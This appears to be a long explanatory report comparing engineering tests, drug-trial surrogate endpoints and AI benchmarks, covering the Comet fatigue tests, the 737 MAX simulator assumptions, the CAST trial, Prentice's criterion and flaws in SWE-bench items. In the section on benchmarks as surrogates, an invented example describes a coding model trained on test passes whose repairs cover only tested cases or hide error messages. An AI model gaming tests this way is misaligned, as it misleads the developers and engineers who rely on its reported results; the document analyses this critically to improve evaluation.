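In *Wind-Tunnel–Flight Correlation of Shock-Induced Separated Flow*, Loving suspected that the Reynolds number caused the error. He suggested that engineers control where the smooth flow over the model became turbulent, so that the slow layer at the back of the wing had the same relative thickness as in flight. This would make the flow less realistic near the front of the wing but more realistic at the back, where the error arose.

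In 1975 engineers at Lockheed, which built the C-141, tested half of a model at Reynolds numbers between those of the earlier tunnel tests and those of flight. Once they allowed for the wings bending and twisting under load, differences in Reynolds number explained the whole discrepancy. But the curves relating separation to Reynolds number had no consistent shape, so nobody could have predicted the flight result by extending a curve from the earlier tests.

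Cahill and Connor looked for a better rule and found a single quantity, calculated from the aircraft's speed and the pressure on the wing, that predicted separation well on the C-141 and on another Lockheed transport, the C-5. It failed on a model with a different type of wing, so they added the position of the shock to the formula. Their first rule had fitted two similar wings over a narrow range of speeds, and nothing in those data showed that it would fail elsewhere. The revised rule still fitted some parts of the new wing better than others.

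Later tunnels reduced the need to extrapolate. *Investigation of transonic Reynolds number scaling on a twin-engine transport* describes how engineers tested a Boeing 777 model at Reynolds numbers from 3 to 40 million and compared the results with flight data. Because they could vary pressure and temperature separately, they could distinguish the effect of the Reynolds number from that of the bending of the model's wings.

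A wind tunnel can be accurate for some flight conditions but not others. Cahill and Connor note that large effects of Reynolds number on the loads on such wings had been seen only when the air separated near the back edge. Engineers who knew this could keep using a small tunnel for conditions without separation.

### The Comet's fatigue test

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered passenger service in May 1952. It flew about twice as high as other airliners of the time, so its cabin had to hold air at a much higher pressure than the air outside. Every flight stretched the cabin's metal skin and then let it relax. This repeated loading can crack metal at a stress it would easily survive once, a process called fatigue.

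The British Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) describes the tests of the Comet's cabin. The normal difference in pressure between the cabin and the outside was about 8.25 pounds per square inch. The rules required a cabin to withstand 1⅓ times that difference without permanent deformation, and de Havilland tested it to twice that difference. Both the company and the Air Registration Board, which set the rules, believed that a cabin that survived twice the normal difference undamaged would not fail from fatigue in service.

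By 1953 specialists had begun to doubt this. De Havilland took a 26-foot front section of cabin that it had already tested to 2P and pressurised it to P about 16,000 times. The skin failed at the corner of a window after some 18,000 cycles, counting earlier tests. The company wanted each aircraft to last about 10,000 flights, and no Comet had yet made many more than 800, so the margin looked ample.

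On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near the island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. A committee reviewed possible causes and thought fire was the most likely. De Havilland's designers did not suspect the cabin, because they believed the 18,000 cycles had removed any doubt about fatigue. Comets returned to service on 23 March after many modifications, none of them to guard against cabin fatigue. On 8 April another broke up near Naples, killing 21.

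The Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government research centre, then put a complete Comet cabin in a tank of water and repeatedly pumped more water into the cabin to simulate flights. A failure under compressed air would have been as violent as a 500-pound bomb. The cabin had made 1,230 real flights, and it failed at the corner of a window after the equivalent of 1,830 more.

| Cabin | Pressurisations before failure | Earlier overloaded to 2P? |
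|---|---|---|
| De Havilland's test section | about 18,000 | yes |
| Aircraft in the water tank | 3,060 | no |
| Aircraft lost near Elba | 1,290 | no |
| Aircraft lost near Naples | 900 | no |

The test section had lasted about 14 times as long as one of the lost aircraft and about 20 times as long as the other. Wreckage from the Elba crash showed fatigue at the corner of an aerial window in the cabin roof. Searchers recovered too little wreckage from the Naples crash to establish its cause, though fatigue could also explain that crash.

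A disagreement about stress made clear why the test section lasted so long. From measurements on the aircraft in the tank, investigators estimated that the stress at the edge of a window reached 43,000 pounds per square inch at normal pressure. De Havilland had calculated 28,000, but this was an average over two or three inches of skin, which hid the peak. The company objected that the higher figure could not be right, because at 2P the stress would double to 86,000, well above the metal's breaking strength of about 65,000, and the test section had survived 2P.

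The inquiry's technical advisers explained the paradox. Metal under enough stress stretches permanently before it breaks, which relieves the places where the stress is greatest. The stress there is then much lower the next time the cabin is at normal pressure. The overload had therefore protected the spots where fatigue cracks would otherwise have started early, but passengers were flying in cabins that had never had this treatment.

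The inquiry called this at least a partial explanation and said that direct proof was impossible. The test section also differed from a real cabin because a stiff wall closed its open end, near the windows that mattered. Chance also played a part, since supposedly identical structures can differ in fatigue life by a factor of nine or more. That variation is enough to explain the three aircraft in the table, but hardly a test section that lasted 20 times as long as one of them. The US aviation regulator's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* attributes the section's long life in large part to the overload.

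De Havilland's chief structural engineer knew that an overload might lengthen the section's life but thought the margin was large enough to cover it. The inquiry considered this reasonable given what engineers knew then. The test to 2P was a good test of whether the cabin would burst, but afterwards the company could no longer use the specimen to find out how long an ordinary cabin would last.

### Certification as a chain of tests

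A regulator must certify an airliner before it can carry passengers. The manufacturer must show by analysis, testing or both that the design meets the rules. No single test could show this, and the Comet inquiry observed that "every test is to some extent a compromise". Manufacturers build up evidence in stages, moving from parts to whole aircraft and from the ground to flight.

Aerospace engineers begin with components, which are cheap to break. De Havilland mounted panels about three feet square, each with a window, on a steel box and raised the pressure to nearly 20 pounds per square inch without a failure. But the box was stiffer than a cabin, so the panels were stressed differently from those in an aircraft. Tests of full-size structures can reveal such differences. After the Comet accidents, the inquiry recommended testing two complete cabins, one under steady loads and one under repeated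 loads. British rules revised in 1956 required a fatigue test on a complete cabin that had not already been used for strength tests.

Flight tests check the conditions that ground tests assume. One witness at the inquiry blamed the Comet crashes on the glue that held stiffening strips to the cabin skin. He argued that the skin cooled much faster than the strips as the aircraft climbed, and that a difference of 60 or 70 °C strained the glue until it failed. Investigators flew a Comet and measured a difference of about 10 °C. The witness replied that they had measured it in steady flight, not during a climb. The court accepted that he had a point but rejected the theory because the glue had a long record in other aircraft and the wreckage showed no weakness in it. The court said that the final test of a process like gluing is experience in service.

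Service experience also changes the tests. Around 1950, repeated loading tests became normal for wings after gusts had caused those of some transport aircraft to fail unexpectedly early. The Comet crashes later showed that cabins needed such tests too. According to the FAA's account, design also changed. The Comet's designers had followed the "safe-life" approach, which gives each critical part a period during which it should not fail. Boeing designed its 707 to be "fail-safe", so that other parts could carry the load if one cracked. Modern "damage tolerance" rules combine the two approaches and require an aircraft to stay safe with the damage it may pick up between inspections. Fatigue accidents continued, including in 1977, when a 707 lost part of its tail, and in 1988, when an 18-foot section of fuselage came off a Boeing 737 in Hawaii.

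This feedback is slow, and many people have died in the crashes that provided it. It also depends on investigators being willing to question earlier tests. The Comets flew again after the Elba crash partly because investigators, reassured by an earlier test result, had paid less attention to the cabin.

### The pilots in the 737 MAX tests

A test can reproduce an aircraft's physics well but represent its pilots inaccurately. The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to bring the nose down. A false reading from a single sensor could activate MCAS in normal flight. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

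Boeing had considered the danger that MCAS might activate when it should not. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigation agency, the NTSB, describes how the company had pilots face this in a simulator. The simulator moved the stabiliser as MCAS would have, and the pilots could see a wheel turning in the cockpit, feel the controls grow heavier and notice the nose drop. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem, correct it immediately and follow a memorised procedure. It therefore classified the hazard as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", and this classification determined which safety requirements the system had to meet.

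The simulation left out the sensor failure that set off MCAS in the accidents. The sensor's false reading also made the captain's control column shake, to warn of an impending stall, and triggered alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews had to work out what was wrong while dealing with all of this. The test measured how pilots respond to one symptom, but Boeing took the result as evidence of how they would respond to the whole failure.

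Pilots also varied in how they responded to the fault. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault in the same aircraft, switched off the electric controls for the stabiliser, and landed safely. The next crew countered the software more than 20 times over about six minutes before losing control. The Ethiopian crew apparently did use the cutoff switches, but the aircraft was still badly out of balance, and the flight data suggest that someone later switched the power back on.

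The NTSB asked the FAA to require assessments that consider every alert a failure might produce. Aerospace America summarised the aim as accounting for how an average pilot might react. Predicting that reaction is harder than matching a Reynolds number. The NTSB said a joint FAA-industry study had found in 2002 that no method existed for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design. It thought that better methods probably existed by 2019, but that certification did not require them. The same problem arises when a benchmark tests an AI system without the people who will use it.

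### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Before a test, an engineer can calculate the Reynolds number to check whether a model and an aircraft match in a quantity known to matter. AI evaluators have no known equivalent. They can compare benchmark items with a company's bug reports in length, programming language or subject, but they have no theory for determining which of these must match for a score to predict performance on those reports. Their position is closer to that of Cahill and Connor, who found a rule that worked on two similar wings and learned that it was incomplete only by trying a third.

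Aircraft also operate within limits that their makers can specify and partly enforce. The Comet had a maximum weight of 107,000 pounds and a valve that opened if cabin pressure rose more than 8.5 pounds per square inch above the pressure outside. General-purpose AI systems have no comparable limits. Weidinger and colleagues point out that developers deliberately make them open-ended, that the same input can produce different outputs, and that a person's interactions with a chatbot may develop over a long time in ways a short test would miss. A system that does one defined job, such as sorting a company's bug reports, is more comparable to an aircraft because an evaluator can sample the conditions it will face.

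Feedback from use is easier for AI developers to adopt. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of a developer who finds that users often misunderstand and misapply working AI-written code. The developer could then add a test of whether people can read the code. But someone has to notice the failure first. An airliner that breaks up in flight leads to an inquiry, and after the crash off Elba the navy recovered about 70% of the aircraft from the seabed. A user who misapplies code may never find out, and even if they report it, the developer may already have replaced the model.

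## Surrogate endpoints in drug trials: when a proxy can stand for an outcome

A drug can kill many people without anyone noticing if the people who take it were already likely to die. If eight of a doctor's hundred heart patients die instead of three, the doctor can't tell from those deaths alone whether the drug was to blame. Researchers find out by comparing death rates between the groups in a randomized trial.

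Ideally, a drug trial measures what patients care about, such as whether they live longer. But such trials need many patients and long follow-up. As DeMets, Psaty and Fleming explain in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, this gives researchers a strong incentive to measure something quicker or cheaper. They might record blood pressure, for example, instead of waiting for strokes. Such a substitute is called a *surrogate endpoint*. A benchmark score similarly stands in for an AI system's results in use, which would take longer to collect. Reliance on a very plausible surrogate once led to patients' deaths, and medical statisticians have spent decades working out when a surrogate can be trusted.

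### How disasters shaped drug testing

In 1906 the US Congress banned interstate trade in mislabelled and adulterated medicines, but companies did not have to test a drug before selling it. The regulator became a separate body in 1927 and took the name Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 1930, according to the agency's *Milestones in U.S. Food and Drug Law*.

In 1937 a company sold the antibacterial drug sulfanilamide as a syrup made with diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent. The syrup killed 107 people, many of them children. FDA Consumer's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981) recounts that most people already considered the 1906 drug law obsolete, but a replacement had stalled in Congress. The replacement passed in 1938 and required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

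Until 1962, American drug manufacturers did not have to show that their drugs worked. The law changed that year, after the sleeping pill thalidomide had caused birth defects in thousands of babies in western Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had kept it off the American market. Although the disaster concerned safety, the new law also required manufacturers to prove that their drugs were effective. The FDA had approved some 4,000 drugs on safety alone since 1938, and in 1966 it commissioned a review of whether they worked. In 1970 a court held that commercial success alone is not substantial evidence that a drug is safe and effective. By the same reasoning, having many users does not show that an AI product helps them.

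Companies now usually test a drug in stages. They start with a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to find a safe dose, then look for signs of an effect in a larger group of patients, and finish with randomized trials on hundreds or thousands. Even these trials can miss rare harms. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has about a 74% chance of producing no cases. Regulators therefore also collect reports after approval. In 1993 the FDA merged several reporting systems into MedWatch, which health professionals can use to report problems voluntarily.

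Voluntary reports work best for detecting harms that are unusual without the drug, and are much less useful when a drug makes a common event more common.

### The CAST trial

Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra, early heartbeats are more likely than other survivors to die suddenly. By the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, and it seemed reasonable to expect the drugs to prevent deaths.

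The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. Its *Preliminary report* (1989) covers 2,309 patients who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. The investigators first gave them encainide, flecainide or moricizine and used portable recorders to see whether the extra beats stopped. One of the drugs worked in 1,727 patients (75%), whom the investigators then randomly assigned to continue with an active drug or take a placebo. Every patient in the drug group had therefore already responded well on the surrogate measure.

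After an average of ten months, the results for encainide and flecainide were as follows.

| | Drug (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from irregular heartbeat, and cardiac arrests that patients survived | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

Patients on the drugs died at about 2.5 times the rate of those on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), or about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. The investigators stopped this part of the trial. Without a placebo group, doctors would have seen the extra beats disappear and 92% of their patients survive, and they might well have thought the drugs were working.

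In a later, more complete count, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. The investigators could not explain how the drugs had killed patients. Fainting, worsening heart failure and other non-fatal problems were equally common in both groups, so monitoring them would not have revealed the danger.

The CAST investigators said they did not know whether their results applied to other kinds of patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* accepts the official warning against giving flecainide to heart-attack survivors whose hearts pump weakly, but argues that doctors later extended the warning to heart conditions that CAST did not study.

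### Why correlation was not enough

Before CAST, doctors knew that survivors with many extra beats died more often than survivors with few. But this was a comparison between different people, and to decide whether to prescribe the drugs, doctors needed to know how removing the extra beats with a drug would change a person's risk of dying.

Lecture slides from the University of Washington illustrate several ways in which a drug's effect on a surrogate can differ from its effect on the outcome. The surrogate may not cause the outcome. Extra heartbeats, for example, might be a by-product of heart damage that would remain after a drug suppressed them. A disease may also cause death in several ways, only one of which involves the surrogate. Or a drug may affect the outcome through a mechanism unrelated to the disease. In CAST, at least one harmful mechanism must have been at work, because merely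 removing a harmless symptom would not have changed the death rate.

A surrogate can also work for one kind of drug and fail for another. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (Baker and Kramer, 2003) gives the example of cholesterol. Statins lower it and reduce heart attacks and deaths. Hormone therapy with oestrogen and progestin also lowers it, and doctors long assumed that this would protect women's hearts, but in a randomized trial the therapy increased heart disease.

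Baker and Kramer show that such failures can happen even when the surrogate and the outcome are perfectly correlated within each group of a trial. For example, suppose S is the amount of a harmful substance in the blood and T is the severity of the disease a year later. Among untreated patients T is exactly 0.2 × S, and among treated patients it is exactly 0.3 × S. If the treatment lowers the average S from 10 to 8, the average T rises from 2.0 to 2.4. Anyone who judged the treatment by S would conclude that it helps, when it makes the disease worse.

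Knowing that the surrogate causes the outcome does not always help, either. In what statisticians call the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the surrogate and improving the surrogate helps patients, yet the treatment harms them, all on average. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) notes that this can happen even if the treatment acts only through the surrogate. Suppose a drug raises a helpful substance by one unit in 80 out of 100 patients and lowers it by one unit in the other 20. Each unit is worth 1 point of health to the 80 but 10 points to the 20. The substance rises by an average of 0.6 units, but health falls by an average of 1.2 points.

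### Prentice's criterion

In 1989, the year of the CAST report, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*. Under his definition, a variable is a surrogate only if a test of whether the treatments differ in their effect on it is also a valid test of whether they differ in their effect on the true outcome.

To turn this into something researchers could check, Prentice required that the surrogate capture everything the treatment does to the outcome. Write Z for the treatment, S for the surrogate and T for the true outcome. In its simplest form, the criterion is

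P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

This means that once we know a patient's surrogate result, also knowing which treatment the patient received doesn't help us predict the outcome. Prentice stated this condition for the rate at which deaths or other events occur over time, given the surrogate's full history up to that point. The surrogate must also help predict the outcome, so P(T | S) must differ from P(T).

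The criterion leads to the definition in one step. We can always write the chance of the outcome under treatment Z as a sum over the possible values s of the surrogate:

P(T | Z) = Σ P(T | S = s, Z) × P(S = s | Z).

If the criterion holds, the first factor on the right no longer depends on Z. The treatment can then change T only by changing how often each value of S occurs, so a treatment that doesn't affect S doesn't affect T. Concluding that a change in S means a change in T also requires assuming that the changes in S don't cancel each other out. Prentice thought this assumption would usually be harmless but had to be justified.

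The drugs in CAST clearly violated the criterion. If it had held, patients on encainide and flecainide would have had the lower risk of death that goes with having few extra heartbeats.

Prentice also discussed breast cancer screening, where researchers considered counting diagnoses of advanced cancer to avoid waiting years for deaths. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that cancers outside it carry almost no risk of death, but narrow enough that women with advanced cancer are equally likely to die of it whether or not they had been screened. Broadening the definition to meet the first requirement makes it harder to meet the second.

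By this definition, a measure is a surrogate only for particular treatments. Blood pressure might be a good surrogate for heart disease when researchers compare two drugs that lower blood pressure, but it is unlikely to work for drugs that lower cholesterol. Smoking habits might serve as a surrogate for lung cancer when researchers compare two educational programmes, but they would be useless for testing a pill meant to prevent the disease.

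Prentice was pessimistic about how often the criterion would hold. In one large trial, the treated group had lower blood pressure and cholesterol and smoked less, but deaths from heart disease did not fall as expected. Molenberghs, Buyse and colleagues (2002) report in *Statistical challenges in the evaluation of surrogate endpoints in randomized trials* that several statisticians considered the criterion too strict for real situations. It is also hard to verify. Researchers test whether the treatment still affects the outcome after they adjust for the surrogate, and if they find no effect, the trial may have been too small to detect one.

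One early remedy was to estimate how much of the treatment's effect the surrogate accounts for. If a drug reduces deaths by 10 percentage points, but by only 2 points after adjustment for the surrogate, then the "proportion explained" is (10 − 2)/10, or 80%. But Molenberghs and colleagues show that this quantity can be negative or greater than 1, so it is not really a proportion. It can also change just because researchers measure the surrogate more precisely.

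### Checking a surrogate across many trials

To decide about a new drug, a regulator only needs to be able to predict the drug's effect on the outcome from its effect on the surrogate, even if the surrogate does not capture everything. Past trials can show how well such predictions work.

Suppose that researchers have data from many trials that measured both. For trial number i, let α_i be the treatment's effect on the surrogate and β_i its effect on the true outcome. Each trial gives one point on a graph, and the researchers fit a line:

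β_i = θ₀ + θ₁α_i + error.

Molenberghs and colleagues measure the fit by a trial-level R², the share of the variation in β that the line accounts for. (Their full version also takes into account the level of the surrogate in each trial's control group.) An R² of 1 would mean that the effect on the surrogate determines the effect on the outcome exactly, and an R² of 0 would mean that the line doesn't help predict the effect on the outcome. Surrogates can therefore be better or worse by this measure, whereas Prentice's criterion either holds or fails.

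They also define an individual-level R², which measures how strongly the surrogate and the outcome are associated among patients who received the same treatment in the same trial. It can be high even when the trial-level R² is low, as with the perfect correlation in Baker and Kramer's argument. A doctor predicting how a particular patient will fare needs the individual-level R², while a regulator judging a new drug needs the trial-level R². *Evaluation of Individual and Trial Level Association Metrics* (2026) compares the two measures and notes that the approach has contributed to drug approval for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. In that case, the surrogate is whether sensitive tests can still find traces of cancer after treatment.

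The approach needs a lot of data. Baker and Kramer thought in 2003 that researchers seldom had enough trials and that the predictions were often too uncertain to be useful. The approach also relies on the new treatment resembling the old ones. *A Bayesian hierarchical meta-analytic method for modelling surrogate relationships* (2019) partly addresses this problem by letting the line differ between classes of treatment while still sharing information among them. No such method can help much with the first drug of a new class. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) points out that trial-level validation also depends on untestable assumptions that researchers often leave unstated.

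### Accelerated approval and aducanumab

Sometimes patients can't wait for a surrogate to pass these checks. In 1992, during the AIDS epidemic, the FDA adopted rules that let it grant "accelerated approval" to drugs for serious conditions that lack good treatments. Under the standard in the FDA's *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024), the drug must affect a surrogate, or another early measure, that is "reasonably likely to predict" a benefit to patients. Slides from the National Academies contrast such surrogates with validated ones, such as blood pressure for stroke, which are known to predict a benefit.

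In return, the company must run a confirmatory trial that measures the benefit itself. If the trial fails, or the company does not pursue it diligently, the FDA may withdraw the approval. The drug's label must also mention the uncertainty. The main risk, which the FDA acknowledges, is that patients may suffer side effects from a drug that turns out not to help them.

Precision Medicine Online reports that 278 drugs received accelerated approval between 1992 and the end of 2021. It also cites an analysis of 104 drugs whose confirmatory trials were unfinished in late 2022, which found that the trials were an average of 20 months late. Congress responded in December 2022 by letting the FDA require companies to have a confirmatory trial under way before approval. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) found that many of the studies the FDA had ordered after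 approving drugs and devices were still behind schedule or overdue.

The most disputed case is aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. It removes amyloid, a protein that clumps into plaques in patients' brains. Plaque decreased in both of Biogen's large trials, but patients' mental abilities declined more slowly in only one, and only at the high dose. In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether the more favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Pharmacy Times' *FDA Committee Does Not Recommend Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer Disease* gives the vote as ten against, none in favour and one uncertain.

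The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021 by the accelerated route, on the grounds that removing plaque was reasonably likely to slow patients' decline. RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, pointed out that the advisers had not discussed this route at their meeting. A congressional investigation later found that the FDA had considered the drug for traditional approval for nine months, then switched to the accelerated route after a three-week review. The investigation concluded that the process was "rife with irregularities" (quoted in Medical Xpress, 2024).

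Biogen abandoned aducanumab in January 2024, before a confirmatory trial could settle whether it worked. By then lecanemab, another drug that removes amyloid, had gone from accelerated to full approval. AJMC's *Biogen Abandons Aducanumab, Pivots Focus to Lecanemab for Alzheimer Disease* (2024) notes that a confirmatory trial had verified lecanemab's benefit. That result is good evidence for lecanemab and makes the FDA's reasoning about amyloid seem stronger than it did in 2021. It does not establish that removing a given amount of plaque brings the same benefit whichever drug is used, and aducanumab's trials are evidence against that.

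Ackley, Flanders and colleagues (2025) report in *Reanalysis of the A4 Study to Formally Evaluate Amyloid Removal* that restricted access to data on individual patients has made it harder for outside researchers to test the question.

### The benchmark as a surrogate

The parts of a drug trial correspond fairly closely to those of an AI evaluation.

| Drug trial | AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Patient | Task |
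| New treatment | New model or training method |
| Control treatment | Previous model |
| Surrogate endpoint | Benchmark result |
| True outcome | Result in use |

For AI benchmarks, Prentice's criterion requires that once we know a model's score, knowing how its developer trained it doesn't help us predict how it will perform in use. This is often doubtful, for example when two models have the same score but only one was trained on the answers.

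An invented example shows how a benchmark can fail after a long record of success. A company tries each new version of a coding system on the same 1,000 bugs from its own software. The surrogate is whether the system's repair passes a set of automated tests. The outcome is whether the company's engineers would keep the repair after reading it. For every version so far, the engineers would keep 80% of the repairs that pass and 10% of those that fail, because the tests sometimes reject a good repair. If s is the share that pass, the share worth keeping is

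0.8s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.1 + 0.7s.

The developer then starts rewarding the model in training whenever its code passes tests. The new version passes far more often, but some of its repairs handle only the cases the tests check, or hide an error message without fixing the fault. The engineers would keep only 55% of its passing repairs.

| Version | Repairs that pass | Passing repairs worth keeping | Failing repairs worth keeping | All repairs worth keeping |
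|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 80% | 10% | 31% |
| 2 | 40% | 80% | 10% | 38% |
| 3 | 50% | 80% | 10% | 45% |
| 4 (new training) | 70% | 55% | 10% | 41.5% |

The formula predicts that 59% of version 4's repairs would be worth keeping. The true figure is 41.5%, which is lower than version 3's, so even the ranking claim is false. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less informative once people aim at it. Version 4's repairs that pass the tests are still more than five times as likely to be worth keeping as those that fail, so a company that checked only this correlation would not notice the problem.

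It could find the problem by having engineers read a random sample of 100 passing repairs from version 4. They would probably judge between 45 and 65 of them worth keeping, well below the usual 80. Showing that version 4 is worse than version 3 would take several hundred readings, because the two versions would be equally good if 60% of version 4's passing repairs were worth keeping, which is within that range.

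To do the equivalent of trial-level validation, the company would collect many past updates and check whether larger score gains went with larger gains in use. It has only two earlier updates. If both came from making the model bigger, they are weak evidence about a new way of rewarding it, just as the record of statins was weak evidence about hormone therapy.

Most public benchmarks are harder to check than the tests in this example. In a drug trial, researchers measure the surrogate and the outcome in the same patients. A public benchmark's items are usually not the tasks its readers care about, so its results can't be paired with outcomes until someone separately measures performance in use.

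### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

The FDA approves a drug for a particular use, its indication, and the trials measure outcomes that matter for that use. A general-purpose model has no single indication. It may repair code, answer questions about symptoms and draft contracts, and a benchmark could be a good surrogate for one of these uses and a poor one for the others. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*, which draws on case studies of eight regulated fields, suggests that genome editing and nanoscience may be more instructive here than drugs. Experts in those fields found it hard to set limits on risk in the abstract, and easier once they knew how the technology would be used.

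A drug also stays the same after its trial, so doctors can still rely on what CAST found about flecainide in 1989. But a developer may replace an AI model within months, and each replacement is in effect a new treatment. Evidence that a benchmark predicted the real-world performance of last year's models may no longer apply to current models by the time it is published.

AI evaluators can run some tests that drug researchers cannot. Each patient in CAST received either a drug or a placebo, and no one could find out how the same person would have fared on the other. Two versions of a model can try to fix the same bug as often as the evaluator likes, and a failed repair in a test harms nobody. Engineers can also judge a repair in an hour. But when the outcome depends on people, as in a Kenyan trial of an AI adviser for clinicians, evaluators have to recruit participants and wait for the results,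 much as drug companies do.

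## Construct validity: whether a benchmark measures the ability it names

A surrogate endpoint only has to predict an outcome, but developers and regulators usually claim more for a benchmark. They say a model reasons well or shows little bias, and they expect this to hold on tasks nobody has tried. Construct validity concerns whether a score supports such a claim. The answer can have legal consequences. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues point out in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* that benchmarks will help decide which general-purpose models the European Union's AI Act treats as posing systemic risks.

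### Two ways a test can miss its target

The psychologist Samuel Messick sorted the threats to construct validity into two kinds. *Construct under-representation* means a test leaves out an important part of the construct. *Construct-irrelevant variance* means scores rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the construct. For example, a driving test held in an empty car park leaves out traffic. If the examiner gives instructions in a language the learner barely speaks, the result also depends on the learner's language skills.

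*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes one mathematics benchmark that leaves out part of the ability it is meant to measure and another that also tests other skills. AIME, an American school competition, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to handle by hand. A model could do well on it and still fail on problems with large numbers, which are hard for language models. GSM8K is a collection of school word problems meant to measure multi-step reasoning, but solving them also takes careful reading and arithmetic. A model that plans every step correctly but makes a multiplication error gets no credit. The designers gave their own model a calculator, but without one, scores depend more on arithmetic.

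Small details in the instructions can have the same effect. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on bAbI, a set of short puzzles, and told them to answer with a single word. However, 52 of the 1,000 items required a two-step route, such as "west north", so a model that followed the instruction got them wrong. Of the 53 models, 47 scored zero on all 52 items. Desai and colleagues noticed that something was wrong and left bAbI out of their analysis.

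### What 445 benchmark papers reported

Bean and colleagues examined how carefully benchmark designers deal with such problems. They collected 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Searching the titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" narrowed these to 2,189. They used the language model GPT-4o mini to remove papers that did not fit, and 29 experts reviewed the remaining 522 by hand. The experts kept 445 papers that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered a set of questions about each.

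| What the papers did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark should measure | 78.2% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Chose items at least partly because they were easy to obtain | 39.3% |
| Scored answers at least partly by exact match | 81.3% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Compared the benchmark with others for similar abilities | 35.2% |
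| Presented any evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

The experts judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested, as is common for terms like "harmlessness", so only about 41% of all the papers had a widely accepted definition of their construct. The experts reviewed a random sample of 46 papers twice, and agreement averaged only 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The figure for statistical tests is probably more reliable than the one for contested definitions, since a reader can check whether a paper includes a test.

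Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Designers should define what they want to measure and test any separate parts of it individually. They should keep other skills from affecting the score, for instance by letting a model retry an answer that was in the wrong format. The items should be a representative sample of the possible tasks, and anyone who reuses an older dataset should report its weaknesses. Designers should also check for contamination, use statistics to compare models, and explain why the benchmark measures what they say it does. Finally, they should study models' errors. If most failures come from something other than a lack of the ability being tested, the benchmark needs to change.

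The review shows what designers reported, and a benchmark may be better or worse than its paper suggests. The review drew on conference papers, so it could miss benchmarks that companies released themselves, such as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI had screened that benchmark's items by hand, but an analysis of the errors still found serious faults.

### Faulty items in two programming benchmarks

In early 2026 the best scores on SWE-bench Verified were rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark. It had at least six experienced programmers review each of the 138 items that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of the items (59.4%).

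In 49 of these, the tests required details of the repair that the task did not specify. The task in one item is to improve pylint, a tool for checking Python code. The tests load a function called get_annotation, a name the task never mentions, so a working repair that uses another name fails. In another 26 items, the tests checked behaviour that the task did not mention. For one item from the algebra library SymPy, the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once. The model receives the report of only one but must pass the tests for all three.

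A model that solved all the items except the 82 would score 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best score was already less than three points below that. The programmers had also looked only at items that o3 often failed, so they were more likely to find tests that reject correct repairs than tests that accept wrong ones.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark from Scale AI. Scale Labs says the benchmark has 1,865 tasks, 731 of them public, and that experts clarified vague task descriptions instead of discarding them. On the public tasks, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

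OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the company's audit of this benchmark. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents then examined the flagged tasks by running tests and reading earlier attempts, and a researcher made the final decision on each. This process classified 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) as broken. Experienced software engineers also reviewed the 286 tasks, five per task, and judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. The audit found four kinds of fault.

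| Fault | What goes wrong | Threat to validity |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | Working repairs fail because they differ in details the task never specified | Irrelevant factors affect the score |
| Underspecified prompts | Models fail because hidden tests check requirements they couldn't have known about | Irrelevant factors affect the score |
| Misleading prompts | Models fail because they followed the instructions | Irrelevant factors affect the score |
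| Low-coverage tests | Incomplete repairs pass | The tests leave out part of the task |

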